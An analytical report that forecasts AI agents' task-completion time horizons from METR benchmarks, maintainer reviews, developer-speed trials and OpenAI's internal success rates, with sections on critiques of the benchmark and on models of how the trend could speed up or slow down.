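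Past AI progress gives little guidance on how long one skill can lag behind a similar one. METR notes that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016, although both are board games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Its 2025 study included almost no other fields with short time horizons, so it could not show whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

There is no time-horizon curve for choosing a research direction, because METR has only a few tasks that test judgment. A forecaster therefore can't include this skill in the formula, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that AI will be able to do it before it can do the engineering. The date from the software curve is best treated as the earliest date for automating whole projects on that trend, and how much later it might happen depends on skills that nobody has yet measured in hours.

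## Why agents do worse on messy work than on benchmark tasks

Agents do worse as work gets messier. Messy work has features that benchmarks leave out, such as unclear goals, missing context and slow feedback. In METR's tests, agents have improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, but even the messiest tasks in the 2025 tests were tidier than a research project.

### How benchmark tasks differ from real work

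METR mostly uses tasks that a program can score. This can make a measured horizon too long, because the program checks only what its author thought to test. A software change can pass every test and still be undocumented, hard to read, or incompatible with what a colleague is building. Automatic scoring can also make the horizon too short. A program may fail a correct answer saved under the wrong file name, while a person would have opened the file and seen that the answer was correct.

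Clear instructions help the agent by sparing it from working out what a vague request means, but they also shorten the task for the person whose time METR measures. If an employee needs two hours to find out what a customer wants and three hours to build it, a benchmark version with the customer's wishes written out counts as a three-hour task. An agent that could also have found out what the customer wants gets no credit for it.

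METR times newcomers, who work slowly because they lack context, and this lengthens the agent's time horizon. The agent also lacks context, such as the notes a company could give it, which shortens the horizon.

For research, the speed of feedback probably matters most. On a programming task, an agent can run its code, read the error and try again within seconds, so it can reach a right answer after many failed attempts. An experiment may take days and still leave the researcher unsure whether the idea or the code was bad. Benchmarks do give less feedback than a workplace in one respect, because an agent usually submits its answer only once, while an employee gets faulty work back with comments.

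METR's original tasks also involve no other people. The agent doesn't have to coordinate with or convince anyone, but it also can't ask anyone questions.

Mistakes also tend to do more damage in real work than in benchmark tasks. Very few tasks in the 2025 suite could be ruined by a single error. Kwa and colleagues included few such tasks partly to save money, since timing people on them costs more.

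### The messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tested whether these differences matter within METR's own suite. They took the tasks that take a person at least a minute and counted how many of 16 features of messy work each one had. The features include limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes on its own, and a need to seek out information. They then compared agents' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone.

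Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. Success rates were lower on the messier half of the tasks than on the tidier half, but they rose at a similar pace from model to model, with no sign of levelling off.

This is the best early evidence that the gap is stable, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even the messier half of the suite is therefore less messy than research, and a trend that holds between two and six points may not hold at twelve.

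*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, has the same limitation. Its author believes that AI is much better at some kinds of work than others, and listed in advance the task features that should reveal the difference. None of them predicted how well agents did except whether a task needs only known approaches, and that was barely significant on one of the measures. The author still believes in the difference and suspects that METR's tasks are too alike to show it, since they are all software tasks that a program can grade.

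### When people judge the code

Researchers can also study messiness by scoring the same work in different ways. In 2025, METR ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Developers who knew the code took about 1.3 hours per task on average. METR scored the agent's work both automatically, with tests written by the projects' maintainers, and holistically, by having a person judge whether the project could use it.

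The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions that people reviewed were ready to use. The common faults were missing tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. That is about a third of the time the whole task would take, so a passing solution could still save most of that time. METR tested only one model on a few tasks, which is enough to show a large gap between passing tests and being ready to use, but not how that gap changes as models improve.

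METR followed this with a larger study in early 2026. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly fix the problem.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. The figure of about half already corrects for this, but not for the agents having only one attempt. A human contributor whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and submits a better version, and many of the agents' faults look easy to repair.

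How much a rejection rate shortens the horizon depends on how steeply success falls with task length. Suppose reviewers reject the same share r of passing solutions at every length. The agent then produces usable work half the time only on tasks where its pass rate p satisfies

(1 − r) × p = 1/2

If reviewers reject 20% of the work that passes the tests, the agent needs a pass rate of 62.5% for half of its attempts to be usable. At the average slope in METR's suite, where the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 with each doubling of task length, this makes the horizon 1.8 times shorter. If they reject 40%, the horizon is 6.7 times shorter. If they reject 50%, the agent would have to pass every time, and no task is short enough to guarantee that. The maintainers' result is close to this point, where there is no 50% horizon for work that is usable at the first attempt.

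By the same calculation, a gap of this kind doesn't change the doubling time if r and the slope stay the same from one model to the next, because every horizon shrinks by the same factor. If newer models write cleaner code and r falls, the horizon for usable work grows faster than the benchmark horizon.

### Developers working with AI

METR's developer-speed trial measured whether people finish real work sooner with AI, which is closer to what a company cares about. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

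The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). *Task-Completion Time Horizons as Core AI Capability Metric*, a summary of METR's work, also includes this result. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that the AI generated, so they spent a good deal of time reading and discarding the rest.

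Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour at the time. This is consistent with the slowdown, because the developers knew their code far better than METR's baseliners know the code in their tasks, and the developers' projects had high standards for documentation and style. Still, someone who had seen only the benchmark would probably have predicted a speed-up, as the developers did.

In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up that used newer tools. Developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

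Both figures probably understate the speed-up because task selection and the use of parallel agents make it harder to measure, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains.

If the two trials were comparable, returning developers would have gone from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, a roughly 1.45-fold increase in their speed relative to unassisted work. Over roughly the same period, the best measured horizon grew about fivefold, from one hour to five. A fivefold longer horizon doesn't imply a fivefold increase in output, because a person who still directs and checks the work limits how much a better agent can help.

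### Cost and judgment in METR's November 2026 tests

In its newest tests, METR examines two parts of messiness separately. The first is cost, which can be high even when a task takes a person little time. Setting up a large training run might take a researcher one day, but the run could use a lot of computing power. METR isolates the effect of cost by comparing tasks that take people the same time but differ in cost.

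Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on more expensive tasks, but that horizons double at a similar rate on expensive and cheap tasks. One plausible reason agents do worse is that they can't try as many things when each attempt is expensive. The pattern matches the messiness ratings from 2025, and it holds for much more capable models.

Judgment is harder to measure because a program can't score it. Agents trailed human experts on tasks without clear, fast feedback. METR used people's opinions as the standard in at least two of these tests.

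In one realistic test of AI research, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, foresee how a model could score well without it, and keep the test cheap enough to run. A poor design may look fine until someone has worked on it for weeks. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs good enough for METR's own research.

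Newsroom America reports a slightly better result for the newest models. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent if a design that meets the bar is worth considering but METR would only run a better one. METR's staff were judging what would help their own work, so other researchers might have found some of the designs useful.

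In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. That test is based on a collection of rated arguments. To score well, a model must tell strong arguments from weak ones when no calculation or experiment can settle the matter.

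Scoring arguments takes little time, so it measures judgment separately from the ability to work for long stretches. But it is a rather indirect test of research skill. A model could rate philosophy poorly and still be good at choosing experiments, or the reverse. A model might also lose points for disagreeing with raters who were wrong.

METR's *June 2026 progress report*, an earlier and broader review, found a similar weakness. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that require strategic judgment, stealth and an understanding of what an adversary will do. The review drew on six benchmarks, information from AI companies, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

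The same review also covers MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. The original program shows exactly what the copy should do, so the agent can keep comparing the two until they match. Something besides length evidently contributed to agents' failures on the other challenges.

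METR has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November results, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied how benchmarks mislead, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

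### The case against the benchmark

Critics objected to METR's chart from the beginning. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus accepted part of it in 2025 but thought an intriguing graph need not mean much. Witkin makes the most detailed case against the chart in *Against the METR graph*, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

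Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are closer to real engineering. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but success rates depend on the tasks' length as well as their messiness, and the models in that paper are now very old. The 30% figure is also no reason to expect slow progress, since success on the messier half was rising.

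The second objection is that models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, which would inflate their scores on those tasks and not others. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's first suite. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

Leaving out the public tasks in version 1.1 made little difference to most models' horizons, though Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell sharply. That test doesn't cover private tasks whose solutions someone else has published. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust some horizons, but there is little sign that it created the trend.

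Witkin's longest argument is about the human completion times. METR found the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Witkin points out that hourly pay rewards slow work, and that only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. The effect on the recorded times may be smaller than it sounds, because the payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks, which would remove slow attempts from the average and make the recorded times shorter.

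There is better evidence that baseliners are slow because they lack context. METR annotated recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. On tasks in general, they spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. Witkin argues that if a specialist could do in one hour what takes a baseliner five, it is misleading to call it a five-hour task when judging whether AI can replace the specialist.

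METR concedes most of this on its results page, where it calls its tasks much "cleaner" than economically valuable work. METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication. However, Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the 2025 paper's authors has answered critics and maintains that the central findings still hold.

Witkin argues that errors in the human times may distort the horizon's growth rate, and not only its level as the usual defence holds, because the errors may be larger on long tasks. A specialist couldn't finish a short task much faster than the recorded time, but might finish a long one in a fraction of it. For example, the recorded times might be right for five-minute tasks, while a specialist would need only 96 minutes for tasks recorded as eight hours. Progress from the five-minute tasks to the eight-hour ones would then be 4.3 doublings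 instead of 6.6, and METR's January estimate of 131 days per doubling would become about 200.

Witkin's logic is right, but the available data suggest that lack of context inflates completion times more on short tasks than on long ones. On the easiest repairs in SWE-bench Verified, METR's contractors took far longer than the estimates for an engineer who knew the code, but this gap didn't appear on the long repairs. Reading instructions also takes up a larger share of the time on a short task. If this pattern holds, removing the effect of missing context would make the measured growth in time horizons faster. This isn't strong evidence, because the contractors tried only four of the easiest repairs, but Witkin offers no measurements showing that long tasks are inflated more.

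One reader of Witkin's article suggested that critics write down how far they expect the trend to carry over to other work, so that someone can test those predictions. That would help, because Witkin and METR agree on most of the benchmark's faults and disagree mainly about which conclusions still hold despite them.

### A constant discount or slower growth

Agents' time horizon on messy work could be a constant fraction of their horizon on benchmark tasks, or it could be growing more slowly, in which case that fraction will keep shrinking.

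If D is the doubling time on the benchmark and D_real the doubling time on real work, the time T in which the gap between the two horizons doubles is given by

1/T = 1/D − 1/D_real

If time horizons on the benchmark and on real work double at the same rate, the gap between them doesn't grow. If they double every 3.6 months on the benchmark and every 5.4 months on real work, the gap doubles every 10.8 months, so a tenfold gap would become about 22-fold after a year. Single horizon estimates are often off by a factor of two, so a year of measurements could easily fail to reveal a difference in growth that would delay a forecast by a year or more.

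Two results support a constant discount. In 2025, METR found that agents improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and in 2026 it found similar doubling times on costlier and cheaper tasks. Both results compare growth directly, and they agree even though the models and tasks had changed a great deal in between. However, both comparisons use METR's own task suites, where even the messier tasks are fairly orderly.

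The study of holistic scoring tested only one model, so it can't help us choose between the readings. The maintainer study covered agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR found that the share of changes maintainers would accept rose almost ten percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but regarded this as only suggestive. A constant discount can produce the same pattern. For example, if agents go from passing 40% of tasks to passing 70%, and maintainers always accept half of what passes, the accepted share rises from 20% to 35%. That is a rise of 15 points, compared with 30 for the benchmark score, even though the quality of the passing work hasn't changed.

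In the judgment results, models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. But nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon that improvement corresponds to, or how many more such improvements a model needs before it can design evaluations as well as a good researcher. The other results don't justify assuming a constant discount here, even though they look like one themselves, because scoring code against tests and deciding what to test are different skills, and the second gives an agent much less to learn from.

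The main evidence for slower growth on messy work is Naam's finding, from AI companies' records of their own work, that the gap with benchmark tasks is widening. Those records cover the kind of work that research automation forecasts are about, but employees also change what they ask of agents as the agents improve. Given the controlled studies, a constant discount is the better default for engineering with a clear goal, but there is not yet a growth rate to extrapolate for work that depends on judgment.

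## Success rates on research work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well agents do the research work that employees give them. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two hours. Faisal relays a horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Much of the gap may come from differences in what the two figures measure, and the published rates aren't enough to tell whether the gap is growing.

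### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the coding agents that the company's research organisation uses every day, so the tasks are work people wanted done rather than tests. "Researcher" means anyone in that organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

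An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and counts only those whose outcome it can determine. Its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These choices probably make the success rates too high for research as a whole. Checking whether a program ran is easier than judging whether an experiment was worth running, so excluding uncertain outcomes favors tasks whose success is easy to check. Researchers also have little reason to delegate a task they expect the agent to fail. The human times are another weakness because they are estimated rather than measured.

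OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

Agents succeed more often when people help. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports count tasks the same way, agents succeeded at more than 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, including successes with help.

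Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition while finishing only a third of day-long tasks by itself.

### Checking training runs and writing inference code

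Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports the same contrast in a TechRadar article on OpenAI's figures.

The odds of success are about 11 times higher for monitoring. At the average slope in METR's suite, an agent would need a horizon 17 times as long to improve its odds that much. Monitoring tasks may take people less time, though, in which case part of the difference comes from task length.

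OpenAI's September report gives a less formal sign that agents are good at some supporting work. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help.

The success rates provide little evidence about the choice of experiments, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents in August. Most of the growth in output since January was in code, technical help and monitoring runs. OpenAI sorted the output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes as a way to track the automation of AI research. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results.

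Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research and development. It also finds that some components are being automated while humans remain involved. These findings fit OpenAI's data, since agents could do well at monitoring without much changing the overall pace of research. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, gives Google's internal success rates. Naam's comparison implies that these correspond to an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

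### Turning the rates into a horizon

Two success rates at different task lengths are enough to fit METR's logistic curve, which gives the odds of success at a task of length t as (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands are centred on the band's geometric midpoint, the two lengths are 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

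In March, the odds of success were 0.30 in the shorter band and 0.15 in the longer one. The odds halved when the length doubled, so the slope β was 1. The 50% horizon was therefore 0.30 × 2.8 hours, or 51 minutes. At that slope, the 80% horizon was a quarter as long, or 13 minutes.

In October, the odds of success were 0.85 at the shorter task length and 0.54 at twice that length. This drop of only about a third gives a β of 0.66. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon was 16 minutes.

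Over these seven months, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimate for METR's tasks, and just outside their interval, which ends at 4.9 months. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, by less than a third, which amounts to a doubling time of 19 months.

The 80% figure is so much slower because the curve became flatter. Agents' odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Extending that pattern down to tasks of a few minutes, as the formula does, implies that agents hardly improved on them, although neither band contains any tasks that short. More data on tasks under two hours would show whether this is true.

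The table shows how much the horizons depend on the slope. The second row uses one slope for both months, halfway between the two fitted slopes. The third row assumes that one task in five was impossible in both months and gives the horizons for the rest.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as reported | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
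| Same slope in both months | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |
| One task in five impossible | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6.0 months |

The same four percentages can therefore support an 80% horizon that doubles about as fast as METR's benchmark trend or one that barely grows.

Small errors in the rates matter for the same reason. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 38% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to under 7. If it were 32%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.3 hours, because it lies close to the shorter band. An error of three points is quite possible, because a band with 50 sessions, the minimum in OpenAI's September chart, would have a standard error of nearly seven points.

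(A higher success rate on the longer tasks flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon, as can happen on METR's own suite.)

### How Naam gets 33 and 41

Naam compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with the horizons predicted from benchmarks. METR hasn't measured every model, so Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The usual way to convert an ECI score into a horizon is to fit a line relating ECI scores to the logarithms of METR horizons, using models that have both, and then use that line to estimate the horizon of a model that has only an ECI score.

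Naam makes this comparison in two ways. In the first, which matches models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The second uses the frontier on 1 September, apparently meaning the best model from any company. There the predicted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of 12 minutes for OpenAI (a ratio of 133) and 9 minutes for Google (a ratio of 177). If Naam used the same internal figures in both comparisons, the predictions for the matched models were about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

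The 12-minute estimate is close to the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's two bands, so Naam's internal figure for OpenAI is plausible. That figure is just as sensitive to the slope.

The matched comparison is better because it measures how a company's models do on that company's work, whereas the frontier comparison may pair one company's best model with another company's tasks. The 26.7 hours also looks too high. If a 50% horizon is about five times as long as an 80% horizon, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of over 130 hours at the start of September, more than three times the work week reported from METR's tests in November.

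When both horizons are measured at 50% success, the ratio falls to 18, with 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 2.2 hours from OpenAI's October rates. This estimate is more reliable than the ratio of 33 because the 2.2-hour figure requires much less extrapolation. It still depends on the 40-hour figure, which is second-hand, and on the assumption that OpenAI's researchers were mostly using models about as good as GPT-6 Astra in October. If many of the tasks went to weaker models, the gap for GPT-6 Astra is smaller.

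### Whether the ECI conversion creates the gap

Naam's addendum addresses the objection that ECI might not be the ideal measure. The objection is reasonable because ECI combines many skills, and two models with the same score can have different time horizons. Converting ECI scores to horizons is also hardest for the strongest models, because METR's older task suite could not measure horizons above 16 hours well.

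But the ECI conversion does not explain most of the gap. Using METR's reported horizon of one work week directly, and assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, gives an 80% horizon of 8 hours. That is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so leaving out ECI makes the gap slightly larger. METR could settle this by publishing 50% and 80% horizons on its TH2 tasks for the models that OpenAI's researchers use.

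Another reply in the addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain the large frontier ratios but not the matched ratios, which don't involve Anthropic's models. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this with, since the company has not released internal success rates in the same detail.

### Harder tasks and impossible ones

People tend to delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which can hide progress in the average success rate. Suppose that at first, 80% of delegated tasks are monitoring, with a 60% success rate, and 20% are inference code, with a 10% success rate. The average is 50%. Later, agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks, but researchers now delegate equal numbers of each. The average rises only to 52%, even though agents got much better at both.

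OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by human time removes the effect of greater length, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March, which would make growth look slower than it was. The agents' output on monitoring runs also grew a lot. Because monitoring is the work they do best, this could have raised the average and made growth look faster than it was.

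Changes in which tasks people delegate would affect estimates of the agents' progress more than estimates of their present success rate. To test for this effect, OpenAI could save the files and instructions for a sample of March tasks and give them to its October agents. If the success rate on those tasks rose much more than the published average, changes in delegation hid some of the progress.

Impossible tasks, by contrast, limit the success rate that any agent can reach. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. No agent or person could succeed at these. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time.

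As the table shows, excluding a fifth of the tasks as impossible raises the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. This reduces the gap by a factor of about 2.7, but most of it remains. Even if half of all tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 4.5 hours, still less than the 6.6 hours that the matched comparison implies.

Impossible tasks could explain much more of the slow growth. They cap the success rate, so it rises less in the bands where agents already do well. This flattens the fitted curve and stalls the 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the doubling time at 80% falls from 19 months to 6. Impossible tasks could also affect Naam's claim that the gap is widening, because it rests on 80% horizons between June and October.

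OpenAI could estimate the share of impossible tasks by asking skilled researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. The share that the researchers also failed would give an upper bound, since some of those tasks may be possible but very hard. OpenAI's 79% success rate on monitoring tasks means that at most about a fifth of them are impossible, but for inference code the share could be as high as three quarters.

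### Expensive tasks

The cost of experiments may also explain the difference between METR's results and OpenAI's. In METR's newest tests, agents did somewhat worse on the more expensive tasks. Research at an AI company often requires costly experiments, so METR's results on expensive tasks should match OpenAI's more closely than its overall time horizon does.

The effect would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. A 33-fold shorter horizon is about five halvings. At METR's average slope, an agent that succeeds at 80% of cheap tasks of a given length would succeed at only 17% of expensive tasks of the same length. The phrase "somewhat worse" suggests a much smaller difference.

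Cost also doesn't explain a widening gap, because METR found similar doubling times for cheap and expensive tasks. If OpenAI recorded the computing cost of each delegated task, researchers could compare success rates at equal cost as well as equal human time. Any remaining gap would have to have another cause, such as vague instructions.

### Whose hours and whose help

Two differences in definition may matter more than the explanations above. One is that METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, who in one experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could count as 15 hours or more on METR's scale. A fivefold difference would reduce the gap at 50% success from a factor of 18 to less than 4. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, but even a factor of two would matter.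 Timing both insiders and newcomers on a few dozen of OpenAI's tasks would show which factor to use.

How human help is counted has a similarly large effect. METR's agents work alone but get complete instructions at the start. OpenAI's researchers can begin with a short request and explain the rest later, but if they do, the headline rates don't count the result as an unassisted success. Some of these interventions allow an agent to succeed when it would otherwise have failed. Others only supply information that METR would have put in the task description, or happen because the researcher changed their mind.

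If agents with occasional help succeed at 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, their 80% horizon is about three hours at METR's average slope, roughly half the horizon predicted for the matched model. That figure overstates what agents can do alone, because it counts every rescue as a success. But it shows that the reason for each intervention matters more than whether anyone intervened. OpenAI could copy an agent's work when someone steps in, let the copy continue alone, and see how often it succeeds.

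Until such data exist, forecasters who want to discount METR's horizon for real research have more reason to use the 18-fold gap at 50% than Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%. Even the 18-fold gap is best read as a combination of weaker performance and different definitions. There is less reason to also assume slower growth, because OpenAI's rates are compatible with a real-work horizon that doubles every three and a half months, and the much slower estimate comes from extending a curve fitted to two points to tasks far shorter than those at either point.

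## What could bend or break the trend

The July 2027 date for a one-month horizon assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time has already fallen once, from about seven months to about four, and there are reasons to expect it to change again in either direction. A one-month horizon is only about two doublings away, so most of these changes would move its date by a few months, but they would move the date for a one-year horizon much further.

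### Jumps, new slopes and drifting doubling times

The trend could jump once, with one model's time horizon landing well above the trend line and later models' horizons growing at the old rate from that higher level. The doubling time could also shift to a new value and stay there, changing the trend's slope. Or it could keep drifting, making each doubling a little quicker or slower than the one before.

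The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| What happens | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes: 3.6 months per doubling | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| One-time jump to twice the horizon | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| Doubling time halves to 1.8 months | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | June 2027 | March 2028 |
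| Doubling time rises to 7.2 months | February 2028 | April 2030 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | July 2027 | January 2029 |

A one-time doubling of the time horizon and a halving of the doubling time give the same forecast month for work-month tasks, but their forecasts for work-year tasks differ by more than six months. One surprisingly good model isn't enough to tell which has happened. Gradual drift in the doubling time has little effect on the work-month forecast, because that horizon is only two doublings away.

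A temporary speedup would leave time horizons longer than on the original trend, even after growth returned to its earlier rate. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would remain about 11 times as long as they would have been without the speedup.

### A curve with an end date

The simplest superexponential model has two numbers. The first doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes a fixed fraction r less than the one before. The first n doublings then take

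t = D × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds D/r. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. If D is 3.6 months and r is 10%, this takes 36 months.

| r | Work-month | Work-year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | June 2027 | May 2028 | November 2032 |
| 10% | June 2027 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
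| 20% | June 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |

The end date is extremely sensitive to r, which nobody can measure well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the general point that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. That is a good reason to distrust dates for very long horizons, but under all three values of r, the time horizon reaches one work-month in the same calendar month.

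The end date is also not meant literally. With r at 10%, the twentieth doubling would take about two weeks, which leaves little time to train and test a new model. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month in early 2029. The horizon would by then be about 90 work-years, so the limit would come too late to affect any target that forecasters use for AI research.

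### Why longer tasks might get easier to reach

One argument for acceleration comes from the definition of the horizon. An AI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, but a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite. So if such an AI ever arrives, the doubling time must shrink at some point before then.

The argument for a steepening trend holds if the AI succeeds at tasks of every length, which human experts don't. But it doesn't establish when the steepening would start. It could start at a horizon of 40 hours or of ten work-years, and only the first would affect a forecast of when AI reaches a work-month horizon.

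Another argument is that longer tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Someone who can plan a week of experiments, keep notes and notice when a result looks wrong may already have most of the skills needed for a month of experiments. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's own set. If difficulty were similarly flat between a week and a month, agents would cross that range quickly, and their time horizons would appear to jump. Difficulty could just as easily rise steeply there, for example if a month is when a project first needs a change of direction.

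The most discussed reason the trend could bend is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Until this autumn, there was little outside evidence on how large that effect is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did roughly 15 interviews and studied the company's own figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

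METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The trend had already sped up before that period began, so this would be a further acceleration.

The public part of the estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind ECI. The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A program then finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, so the scale can continue after any one of them saturates.

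METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

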